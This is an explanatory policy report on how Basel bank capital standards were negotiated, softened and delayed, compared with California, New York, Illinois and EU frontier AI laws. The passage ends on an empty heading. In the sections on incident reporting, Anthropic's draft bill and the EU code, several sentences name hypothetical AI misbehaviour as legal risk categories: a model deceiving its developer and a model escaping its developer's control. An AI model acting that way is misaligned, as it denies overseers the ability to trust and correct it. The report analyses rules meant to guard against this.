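Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it doesn't have to repay, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. Losses reduce capital before they reach depositors. The usual measure of a bank's safety divides capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less.

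| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Business loans | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 |

Suppose this bank owes depositors 952 and has 48 of capital. Its ratio is 48/600, or 8%. If it writes off 30 of business loans, its capital falls to 18 and its ratio to about 3%. A loss of more than 48 would leave it unable to repay all its depositors.

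Suppose a bank has capital of 48 and risk-weighted assets of 600, and its supervisor demands a ratio of 10%. The bank can raise 12 from shareholders and put the money in government bonds, which have a risk weight of zero. It can also exchange 120 of business loans for government bonds, which cuts its risk-weighted assets to 480. If the rules let it estimate its own risk weights, it can reach the same 480 by weighting its 400 of mortgages at 20% instead of 50%. Only the first method adds capital, and the third changes only the calculation. The stringency of a capital rule therefore depends on the risk weights and the definition of capital as well as the headline ratio.

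### Standards without legal force

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision negotiates international bank capital standards. Central bank governors from ten leading economies set it up in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets. It now has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. Some researchers see it as a model for setting AI standards.

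The Committee decides by consensus, and members promise to put its standards into effect at home. A legislature or agency still has to adopt them, so banks that dislike a standard can fight it both while the Committee is negotiating it and when their own country is adopting it.

### The 8% ratio of 1988

The first agreement followed from the Latin American debt crisis of 1982. Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, and the banks complained that this would help Japanese rivals that held less. Talks in Basel moved slowly until January 1987, when the United States and Britain announced a joint standard. Foreign banks wanted access to New York and London, so other governments had good reason to agree. As with the tanker rules, a powerful country's readiness to act alone made agreement easier.

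The 1988 accord, later called Basel I, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Half had to be core capital, mostly shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. The other half could include items that particular countries wanted to count. Japanese banks owned large blocks of shares that had risen in value, and the accord let banks count 45% of such unrealised gains. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 600 needed capital of 48. If it had 24 of core capital and 50 of unrealised gains, it could count 46.5 without raising any money. Japanese share prices fell by more than 60% between the end of 1989 and August 1992, which wiped out much of this capital as the deadline approached.

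In a working paper for the Committee, Jackson and colleagues (1999) found that the average capital ratio at major banks in member countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The average bank was already above the 8% minimum when the accord appeared, so the accord mainly put pressure on weaker banks. National rules and investors were also pushing banks to hold more capital, so the accord's own effect is hard to isolate.

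Basel II, agreed in 2004, kept the 8% minimum capital ratio but let large banks use their own models to set risk weights. The British mortgage lender Northern Rock raised its interim dividend by about 30% in July 2007, after its supervisor approved its models, and seven weeks later depositors were queuing to withdraw their savings.

### Basel III and the softer liquidity rule

After the 2008 crisis, the Committee raised the requirement for common equity, the form of capital that absorbs losses most reliably. The old rules had in effect required only 2% of risk-weighted assets. Basel III, agreed in 2010, required 4.5% plus a buffer of 2.5%, and more for the largest banks. The bank in the example would need 42 of common equity instead of 12. In return, reluctant governments had until 2019 to apply the full requirement.

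Basel III also introduced a liquidity rule, because a bank with enough capital can still run out of cash. From 2015 each bank was to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Banks objected that they would have to buy government bonds instead of lending while the European economy was weak.

In January 2013 the officials who oversee the Committee softened the rule in three ways. They let banks count some shares, lower-rated corporate bonds and mortgage-backed securities as liquid assets. They lowered the share of deposits assumed to be withdrawn, from 75% to 40% for many company deposits. They also phased in the requirement, from 60% in 2015 to 100% in 2019. For such a company deposit of 100, a bank would have needed 75 of liquid assets in 2015 under the original version, but needed only 24 (60% of 40) under the new one.

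Countries could still set stricter rules than the weaker version required. American regulators required 80% of the full amount from their largest banks in 2015 and 100% by 2017, two years ahead of the Basel timetable. They also didn't count mortgage-backed securities issued by private firms toward that amount.

### What adoption on paper concealed

In 2012 the Committee began to review whether its members' rules matched the standards. It gives each member one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. Most members got the top grade for their capital rules, often after amending them during the review. In December 2014 it graded the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant". The EU had cut the capital requirement for loans to small businesses and exempted many derivatives contracts with companies from a capital charge.

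The only penalty for a poor grade is embarrassment. The EU kept both concessions when it adopted the final Basel III package in 2024, yet the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes every part except the market risk rules as fully implemented since January 2025.

These reviews compare legal texts, so they can't show whether banks with the same rules hold the same capital. The Committee tested that separately in 2013 by asking 32 large banks to assess identical hypothetical loans. Differences between their models could move a reported capital ratio of 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, although most banks were within one percentage point of the benchmark. These results helped persuade the Committee to add an output floor in 2017, which prevents a bank's models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the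 standard weights would give. In the example, a bank whose models gave 400 would have to use the floor of 435 instead.

Some gaps between adopted standards and actual practice are deliberate. In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political scientist Andrew Walter studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and investors pressed them to adopt international standards. He found much "mock compliance", in which a government adopts a standard but lets banks and companies depart from it. This was most likely where real compliance would be expensive for domestic firms and outsiders could not easily detect violations.

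Capital rules are open to this because the ratio depends on banks admitting their losses. A bank can lend a failing customer the money to pay the interest on an existing loan and keep reporting that loan as sound. If the example bank hid its loss of 30 this way, it would report a ratio of 8% instead of 3%. A foreign analyst can read the law and the published ratio but not the loan files.

Mock compliance doesn't explain why a regulator would choose rules it lacks the staff to apply. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in the Developing World* (2020), by Emily Jones and colleagues, examines this question through case studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Committee designed Basel II and III for large international banks, and most poorer countries had no part in the negotiations. Their governments adopted parts of the standards anyway, often to reassure foreign investors and regulators,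 to help domestic banks expand abroad, or because the IMF and World Bank encouraged it. Officials also wanted the respect of their peers in other countries.

Angola is one of the book's cases of mock compliance. Its authorities wanted to keep the country's banks connected to the international financial system, but strict enforcement would have hurt banks with political ties. Ethiopia, which then kept foreign banks out, had much less reason to adopt the newer standards and largely ignored them.

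Adoption in such countries is a poor measure of protection, and complicated rules may take supervisors' time away from basic checks, such as whether banks are lending to their own directors. The case studies make this plausible but don't measure how many checks supervisors gave up. They also cover partial adoption, so "Basel III" may mean a new definition of capital in one country and a full set of models in another.

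### The American proposals, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, American regulators proposed adopting the last parts of Basel III for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023) estimated that common equity requirements would rise by 16% overall, and that most banks already had enough capital to comply. Bloomberg Law's *Biggest Banks Face 19% Boost in Capital Mandates in US Plan* (2023) put the increase for the eight largest banks at about 19%. These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a 19% increase would raise a $60 billion requirement to about $71 billion.

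The banks fought the proposal in public. Axios' *Behind Wall Street’s big win with regulators* (2024) describes advertisements during football games warning that the proposal would reduce lending, and an industry group's threat to sue. According to American Banker's *Banks' fight against capital rules reaches Sunday Night Football*, Klein, a former Treasury official, had never seen anyone advertise to football viewers about a technical capital rule.

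*Most public comments oppose proposed capital standards* (ABA Banking Journal, 2024) reports a law firm's count of 356 comment letters, over 97% of which opposed the proposal or expressed concern. About 86% of these critical letters came from outside banking. Comment letters aren't a representative sample of public opinion, but some of the concerns were independent of the banks' campaign. For example, housing advocates and some Democratic senators feared that mortgages would become more expensive for poorer families, because the proposal set higher risk weights for home loans than Basel did.

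Barr (2024), then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, announced a much milder version in a speech titled *The Next Steps on Capital*. It lowered the mortgage weights to the Basel level and exempted banks with assets of $100 billion to $250 billion from most of the changes. Axios reported that Jeremy Kress, a law professor who used to work on bank regulation at the Federal Reserve, called it "a nearly complete surrender". The American Bankers Association still complained that any increase would be costly. The agencies had not formally proposed this version when the administration changed in January 2025.

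The new leadership started again. In March 2026 the agencies issued three linked proposals, which together would lower requirements.

| Version | Estimated change in the largest banks' common equity requirement |
|---|---|
| Proposal of July 2023 | +19% |
| Plan of September 2024 | +9% |
| Proposals of March 2026 | −2.4% |
| The same, with changes to stress tests | −4.8% |

Comparisons between rows are approximate because each estimate is relative to the rules at the time and covers a slightly different group of banks. In his dissent, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) also counts a recent cut to a separate limit on borrowing. With that cut included, the requirement for tier 1 capital, a slightly broader category, falls by 6%, or $60 billion, for the eight largest banks. These banks hold about 60% of the sector's assets, according to a later Barr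 speech on the website of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee.

Most of the reduction comes from a new formula for the surcharge on the largest banks, not from the American version of Basel III. Barr attributes a 3.8% cut to the new formula. The three proposals together cut requirements by 2.4%, so the rest of the package must raise them by about 1.4%. Part of the 3.8% cut comes from bringing the American method for setting the surcharge closer to the international one, which is less strict.

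Officials disagree about whether the result still meets the Basel standard. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff told the Board that requirements would remain higher overall than Basel's. One reason is that American banks could no longer use their own models for credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay. Barr counts more than 20 important points on which the proposal is weaker than Basel. For market risk, the risk of losses when prices move, the proposal drops the output floor and makes the standard calculation a maximum instead. Both can be right, because strict rules for loans can outweigh lenient rules for trading in the total. But a bank that mostly trades would benefit from the lenient parts more than one that mostly lends.

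Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision and voted against the 2023 proposal, told the same meeting that the United States should question its membership if the Committee demanded "blind adherence". Banks have since asked for further cuts, including to the capital they hold for trading and for unused credit card lines, according to the Miami Herald. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the stress-test changes on 30 September. The advocacy group Better Markets has sued, accusing Bowman of secretly meeting bank chiefs to shape the rules. In November the Federal Reserve asked the court to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending, according to Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*. On 1 December Bowman told Congress to expect a final vote by the end of the month, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*.

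### Europe waits for America

The American delay has already weakened rules elsewhere. The Basel Committee finished its new market risk standard in 2019, and EU law was due to apply it from January 2025. That law lets the European Commission postpone the standard for up to two years, or soften it for up to three, if other countries depart from it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that banks compete for trading business across borders, so a strict rule in one place can move business to another.

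The Commission used both years of delay, mainly because the United States had not set out its own plans. In June 2026 the Commission adopted three years of relief starting in January 2027. Any bank whose requirement would rise under the new standard can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. The EU would apply the standard on its revised schedule, but the standard would not raise those banks' requirements until 2030. The European Parliament and the Council were still reviewing the measure in early August, according to Mondaq's *Daily FSR Update* (2026).

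In January 2025 Britain's regulator also postponed most of the final Basel III package by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. It later put off the part on banks' own market risk models until 2028. Canada and Japan went ahead without waiting for the United States.

The temporary relief may become permanent. In May, Wilkes reported that the European Commission would draft new market risk rules to keep European banks level with American ones (*European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, 2026). But in December, the Commission's final reforms were likely to exclude a rebate for banks using the standard calculation (Wilkes, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, 2026).

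### A floor or a ceiling?

One reading of this history is that members could agree on a common standard only by weakening it. The Committee decides by consensus, so the least willing member has a lot of bargaining power, as in the games where the lowest proposal bound everyone. Japan was allowed to count unrealised gains as capital and reluctant Europeans got a long transition, but the agreements still raised requirements. The rise in common equity from 2% to 7% is a large gain even if some countries weakened it in minor ways. The record can't show whether each concession was necessary, because nobody knows which members would have rejected the agreement without it.

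Another reading is that the international minimum came to act as a maximum. The European Commission's 2011 draft of Basel III would have left member states little room to demand more than the common EU requirement. Britain and Sweden objected, and the final law let countries add extra buffers. In the United States, the 2024 plan cut mortgage weights to the Basel level, and the 2026 proposals move the surcharge closer to the international method. Opponents of a strict national rule can cite the international minimum to argue that anything more puts local banks at a disadvantage.

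The evidence that the international standard acts as a ceiling on national rules is weaker overall. American regulators exceeded the Basel liquidity rule and surcharge for years, and Switzerland has long required more of its biggest banks. Federal Reserve staff estimate that even the 2026 American version is stricter than Basel in total. Softer international terms didn't prevent any of this. For market risk, the common standard has instead failed as a floor. After the largest market delayed it, the EU and Britain did too, as the participation models predict when a major party stays out.

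The strict American proposal may also have crowded out a moderate one. If regulators had opened with the 9% version in July 2023, they might have finished it before the 2024 election, but they took almost 14 months to produce it. A bank that had to hold 60 units of capital would have needed about 65 under that version, compared with less than 59 under the March 2026 proposals.

The moderate version was certainly available by September 2024, but it is doubtful that it had enough support. Two of the six Federal Reserve governors who voted in 2023 were against the original. Banks opposed any increase, and they might have fought an initial proposal of 9% just as hard and bargained it down further. The new leadership could also have rewritten a finished rule, although that would have meant repealing requirements already in force. The moderate version probably lost its best chance because of the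 delay, but it isn't clear that the chance was ever good.

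## AI laws: strict proposals, lighter statutes and postponed duties

American regulators proposed a strict bank capital rule in 2023, but less than three years later they were proposing to lower requirements. California's first bill on frontier AI models was also strict, and the governor vetoed it. A lighter bill became law exactly a year after the veto, and New York and Illinois soon followed. The European Union did pass a demanding AI law, but postponed part of it days before that part was due to apply.

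### The bill California's governor vetoed

Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

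The bill would have prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. This was its most demanding provision and probably the hardest to implement, because the bill didn't define an unreasonable risk. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols. Even a careful company couldn't have been certain in advance that it was complying.

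OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with the legislature on another approach.

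These reasons are hard to reconcile with the law that Newsom signed a year later. That law has the same compute threshold, also doesn't distinguish high-risk settings from others, and applies most of its duties to fewer companies. How burdensome the duties were probably mattered more to the outcome than the scope that the veto message criticised.

### The bills clause by clause

California's second bill, SB 53, also by Wiener, became law on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. In the table, casualties are deaths or serious injuries.

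| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100m | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100m | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the full duties | Any that trains such a model | Revenue over $500m | Computing costs over $100m | Revenue over $500m | Revenue over $500m |
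| Harm in question | Mass casualties or $500m damage | Over 50 casualties or $1bn damage | 100 casualties or $1bn damage | Over 50 casualties or $1bn damage | Over 50 casualties or $1bn damage |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 10% and 30% of the model's computing cost | $1m each | $10m and $30m | $1m and $3m | $1m and $3m |
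| Main duties begin | 2025 | January 2026 | Superseded in March 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

SB 1047 would have required a developer's safety plan to keep the risk of critical harm from being unreasonable. SB 53, a lighter law, instead requires a large developer to publish and follow a plan describing how it tests for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the plan.

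In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature finds that the major developers had already adopted such plans voluntarily, although their reporting was uneven. Judged against that baseline, as Downs and colleagues would judge a treaty, the law required few new precautions. It mainly made existing promises enforceable and prohibited false statements about them. This encourages a company to keep its promises but also to promise less. The law slightly limits the second effect by requiring a company to publish and justify any significant change to its plan within 30 days.

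SB 53 was stricter earlier in 2025. According to the committee, lawmakers changed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered.

Before these cuts, the bill had passed the same committee 10–0 and the Senate 37–0, so the stricter version seems to have had enough votes in the legislature. The concessions may have been aimed at industry and the governor. Some trade groups still opposed the bill afterwards, but the committee cautioned that others might not have had time to update their positions.

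Lawmakers also narrowed which incidents companies must report. SB 1047 would have covered theft of a model, or a model acting on its own, if the event clearly increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that dangerously deceives its developer. A developer would usually not have to report a cyberattack by its model that caused $200 million of damage but hurt nobody. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that this higher threshold reduces companies' work but may leave governments less able to prevent future harm.

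### How much would a violation cost?

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and spent $500 million on computing to train a model. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent danger. The original RAISE Act would have allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of the developer's annual revenue.

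Publishing a plan that already exists costs little, so even a small fine may be enough to make a developer do it. The fine is a weaker deterrent if following the plan would mean postponing a profitable release. This developer's revenue is about $385 million a week, and losing even 1% of that would cost it more than the maximum penalty for a single violation. Bad publicity or private lawsuits may be a stronger deterrent, but the statute doesn't determine how much they would cost the developer.

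### New York and Illinois

The original RAISE Act required developers to adopt safety protocols before release and review them every year (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). After the technology industry lobbied against it, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). The amendments replaced much of its text with California's (MultiState, 2026, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

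New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further reporting rules and charges large developers for its costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amended act made the definition of catastrophic harm stricter by lowering the threshold from 100 or more casualties to more than 50.

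The original version would have imposed the full duties on a laboratory that spends $300 million training a model but has few customers. Because the amended version applies those duties based on revenue instead of computing costs, the laboratory only has to publish basic information about its models and report incidents.

This may be a case of a weak rule crowding out a strict one. New York's legislature had passed the strict version, but California's law then gave Governor Hochul an alternative that another state had already adopted. Hochul might still have vetoed the original if California had passed nothing. President Trump had also just issued an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding over their AI laws, which gave New York another reason not to stand out.

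Unlike California, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028, National Law Review reports. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it is substantially complying with the act, and the company must publish a redacted report. California's SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026. SB 53 would have required them from 2030, two years later than Illinois, but California deleted that provision as part of its concessions.

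The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, the same arrangement led auditors to report falsely that plants were below the pollution limit. A trial there fixed this by assigning auditors at random and having their work independently rechecked, but Illinois has no equivalent of either measure. Its auditors will also check a plan the developer wrote, so a thorough audit of an undemanding plan would add little protection.

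### Did the strict bill block the lighter ones?

SB 1047 clearly didn't prevent a lighter law in California for long. It might have delayed one if legislators could have passed a bill like SB 53 in 2024. But no such bill on catastrophic risk reached Newsom that year, so the evidence doesn't show that a weaker rule was available for SB 1047 to crowd out.

The veto also caused less delay than it appears to have. SB 1047's duties would have begun in 2025, but its penalties for harmful violations would have applied only from 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect.

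There is better evidence that the strict bill, SB 1047, helped lead to SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and SB 53 adopted some of its proposals. The committee's analysis also cites SB 1047 as an inspiration for SB 53. Both bills include whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster.

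Many of the same people were also involved. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised further work on legislation in a press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action later sponsored SB 53. Wiener called the veto a "setback", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, but he introduced a new bill about three months later.

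Companies also changed their positions. Anthropic gave SB 1047 a mixed verdict but later supported SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but, according to Mondaq, endorsed Illinois's SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" and added that the laws of the three states were starting to form a national framework.

OpenAI's change of position can't be due only to milder terms, because SB 315 includes the audits that California had dropped. Companies may prefer three similar state laws to many different ones, or hope that the states' approach will become the federal one. AI systems also became more capable between 2024 and 2026, which could have made legislators and companies more willing to accept rules whatever happened to SB 1047. SB 1047 probably helped by giving later negotiators a text to cut down, but nobody can tell how much support the lighter laws would have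 had without it.

### Bills in Congress

Two provisions that the states dropped have returned in federal proposals. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to be able to shut down their systems. They also introduced the bipartisan Frontier Act, which would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026).

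Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft builds on a framework the company published in June. The framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would include some of the well-funded laboratories that the state laws mostly exempt.

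Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each company. They would have to report any imminent risk of the listed kinds within 72 hours.

The draft would also let the government block a model, which none of the three state laws does, but the grounds are narrow:

- The risk must be foreseeable and near-term.
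- The harm at stake must be over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

SB 1047 would have required the developer to decide whether a model posed an unreasonable risk and, if so, to hold it back. Under Anthropic's draft, a company could release the model unless the government proved its case in time. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, described this as a power to "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The government would need evidence about a model's abilities before release, much of it from the company and its evaluators. The draft's narrower test is easier for a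 court to apply, but it would not cover a serious risk that officials couldn't yet show to be near-term.

The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed it before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin, although federal evaluations could serve a similar purpose. The greater danger is that Congress could keep the override but weaken the federal duties. That would be an unusually clear case of a weak rule replacing a stricter one, because federal law would prohibit the stricter state rule. The draft is one of several competing proposals, and the Trump administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight.

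### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets broad duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these duties. Companies that sign and follow it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

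Independent experts wrote the code in consultation with companies, campaign groups and others. The biggest dispute over its safety chapter was which risks companies had to examine. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, required companies to examine only four and moved others, including discrimination, to an optional list. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained that this made protecting fundamental rights voluntary.

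The final code of 10 July 2025 kept the four compulsory risks (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation). It also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the critics regained part of what they had lost.

Industry groups also objected to outside evaluation, arguing that the AI Act didn't require it. The final code keeps the requirement but lets a company skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has tried and failed to find qualified evaluators. The second exception makes the rule easier to meet while evaluators are scarce, but weakens a company's incentive to help create more. The published drafts and complaints show what each side wanted, but not which complaints persuaded the drafters.

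The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Unlike a country that stays out of a treaty, a company that refuses the code still has to obey the AI Act and prove its compliance some other way. The code could therefore be stricter than a purely voluntary agreement and still keep most of the large developers.

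### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act has a separate set of duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets credit. Providers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, whatever the size of the underlying model.

These duties depend on technical standards that weren't ready. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to turn such terms into specifications that a company could test against. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, so companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

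In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the duties until the standards and testing arrangements were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most uses. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this proposal. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
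| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. A 16-month delay reduces the protection from these rules over the first ten years by about 13% if companies would otherwise have complied immediately. The real loss is probably smaller, because few companies could have complied confidently without standards.

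The fixed dates give companies certainty and remove any reason to stall the standards in order to extend the deadline. But the duties will start no earlier if the standards are ready sooner, and lawmakers may face pressure for another delay if the standards are late again. Unlike the postponed American exhaust limits, the postponed duties have no interim version. The same amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports these dates.

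### The first months of European enforcement

The delay didn't affect the rules for general-purpose models. Providers' duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

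The AI Office first used these powers later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right for all the requests, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler is the better source because he is a lawyer who represents providers. The confusion may come from the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, who posted about the requests on the weekend of 29 August.

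Virkkunen later said that the AI Office had sent questions about safety to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered independent evaluations, security and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation.

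A request is only a preliminary step and doesn't mean a company has broken the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing the answers and had announced no violations or fines. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is about four safety specialists for each of the 10 or so companies, far more than most of the regulators in the case histories had. But each company can train several complex models a year, and the staff have other duties. In a report, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

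### Why count operations?

The European and American laws both use computation to decide which models need the most scrutiny, but the three states set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

Before training a model, developers can estimate how many operations it will need. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments needs about 10^25 operations. One with a trillion parameters and the same data needs about 10^26. The estimate covers only the initial training, but SB 53 also counts later stages, which can push a model over the limit.

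Tests of dangerous abilities can't give an answer this early, because a developer can't fully test a model that doesn't exist yet. SB 53 states the reasons for a simple measure. When California's technology department recommends new definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the measure is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Computation limits are simple, but computation is an imperfect guide to risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's limit, even though American government tests found them much easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better training methods will make the problem worse. If the computation needed for a given dangerous ability halved every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would fall below the American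 limit almost immediately and below the European one in a little over three years.

Fixed compute limits will cover more models over time. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will no longer be among the most capable, so a fixed limit can cover too many models. It can also miss some of the dangerous ones.

The limit therefore needs updating, and the laws differ in who can do it. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations on other grounds, such as its number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* states that the threshold is also under review. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the American limit every year. Under SB 53, the technology department can only recommend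 changes, and the legislature has to pass a new law to make them.

Training compute is a better guide to who must run tests than to which models are safe. The EU and the states use it mainly to decide who must test, and leave the choice of safeguards to later assessments. A threshold that is too low makes some developers run unnecessary tests, while one that is too high leaves a dangerous model untested. This is a reason to prefer the lower European threshold, provided the extra companies it covers can afford the tests.

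### Data that don't exist yet

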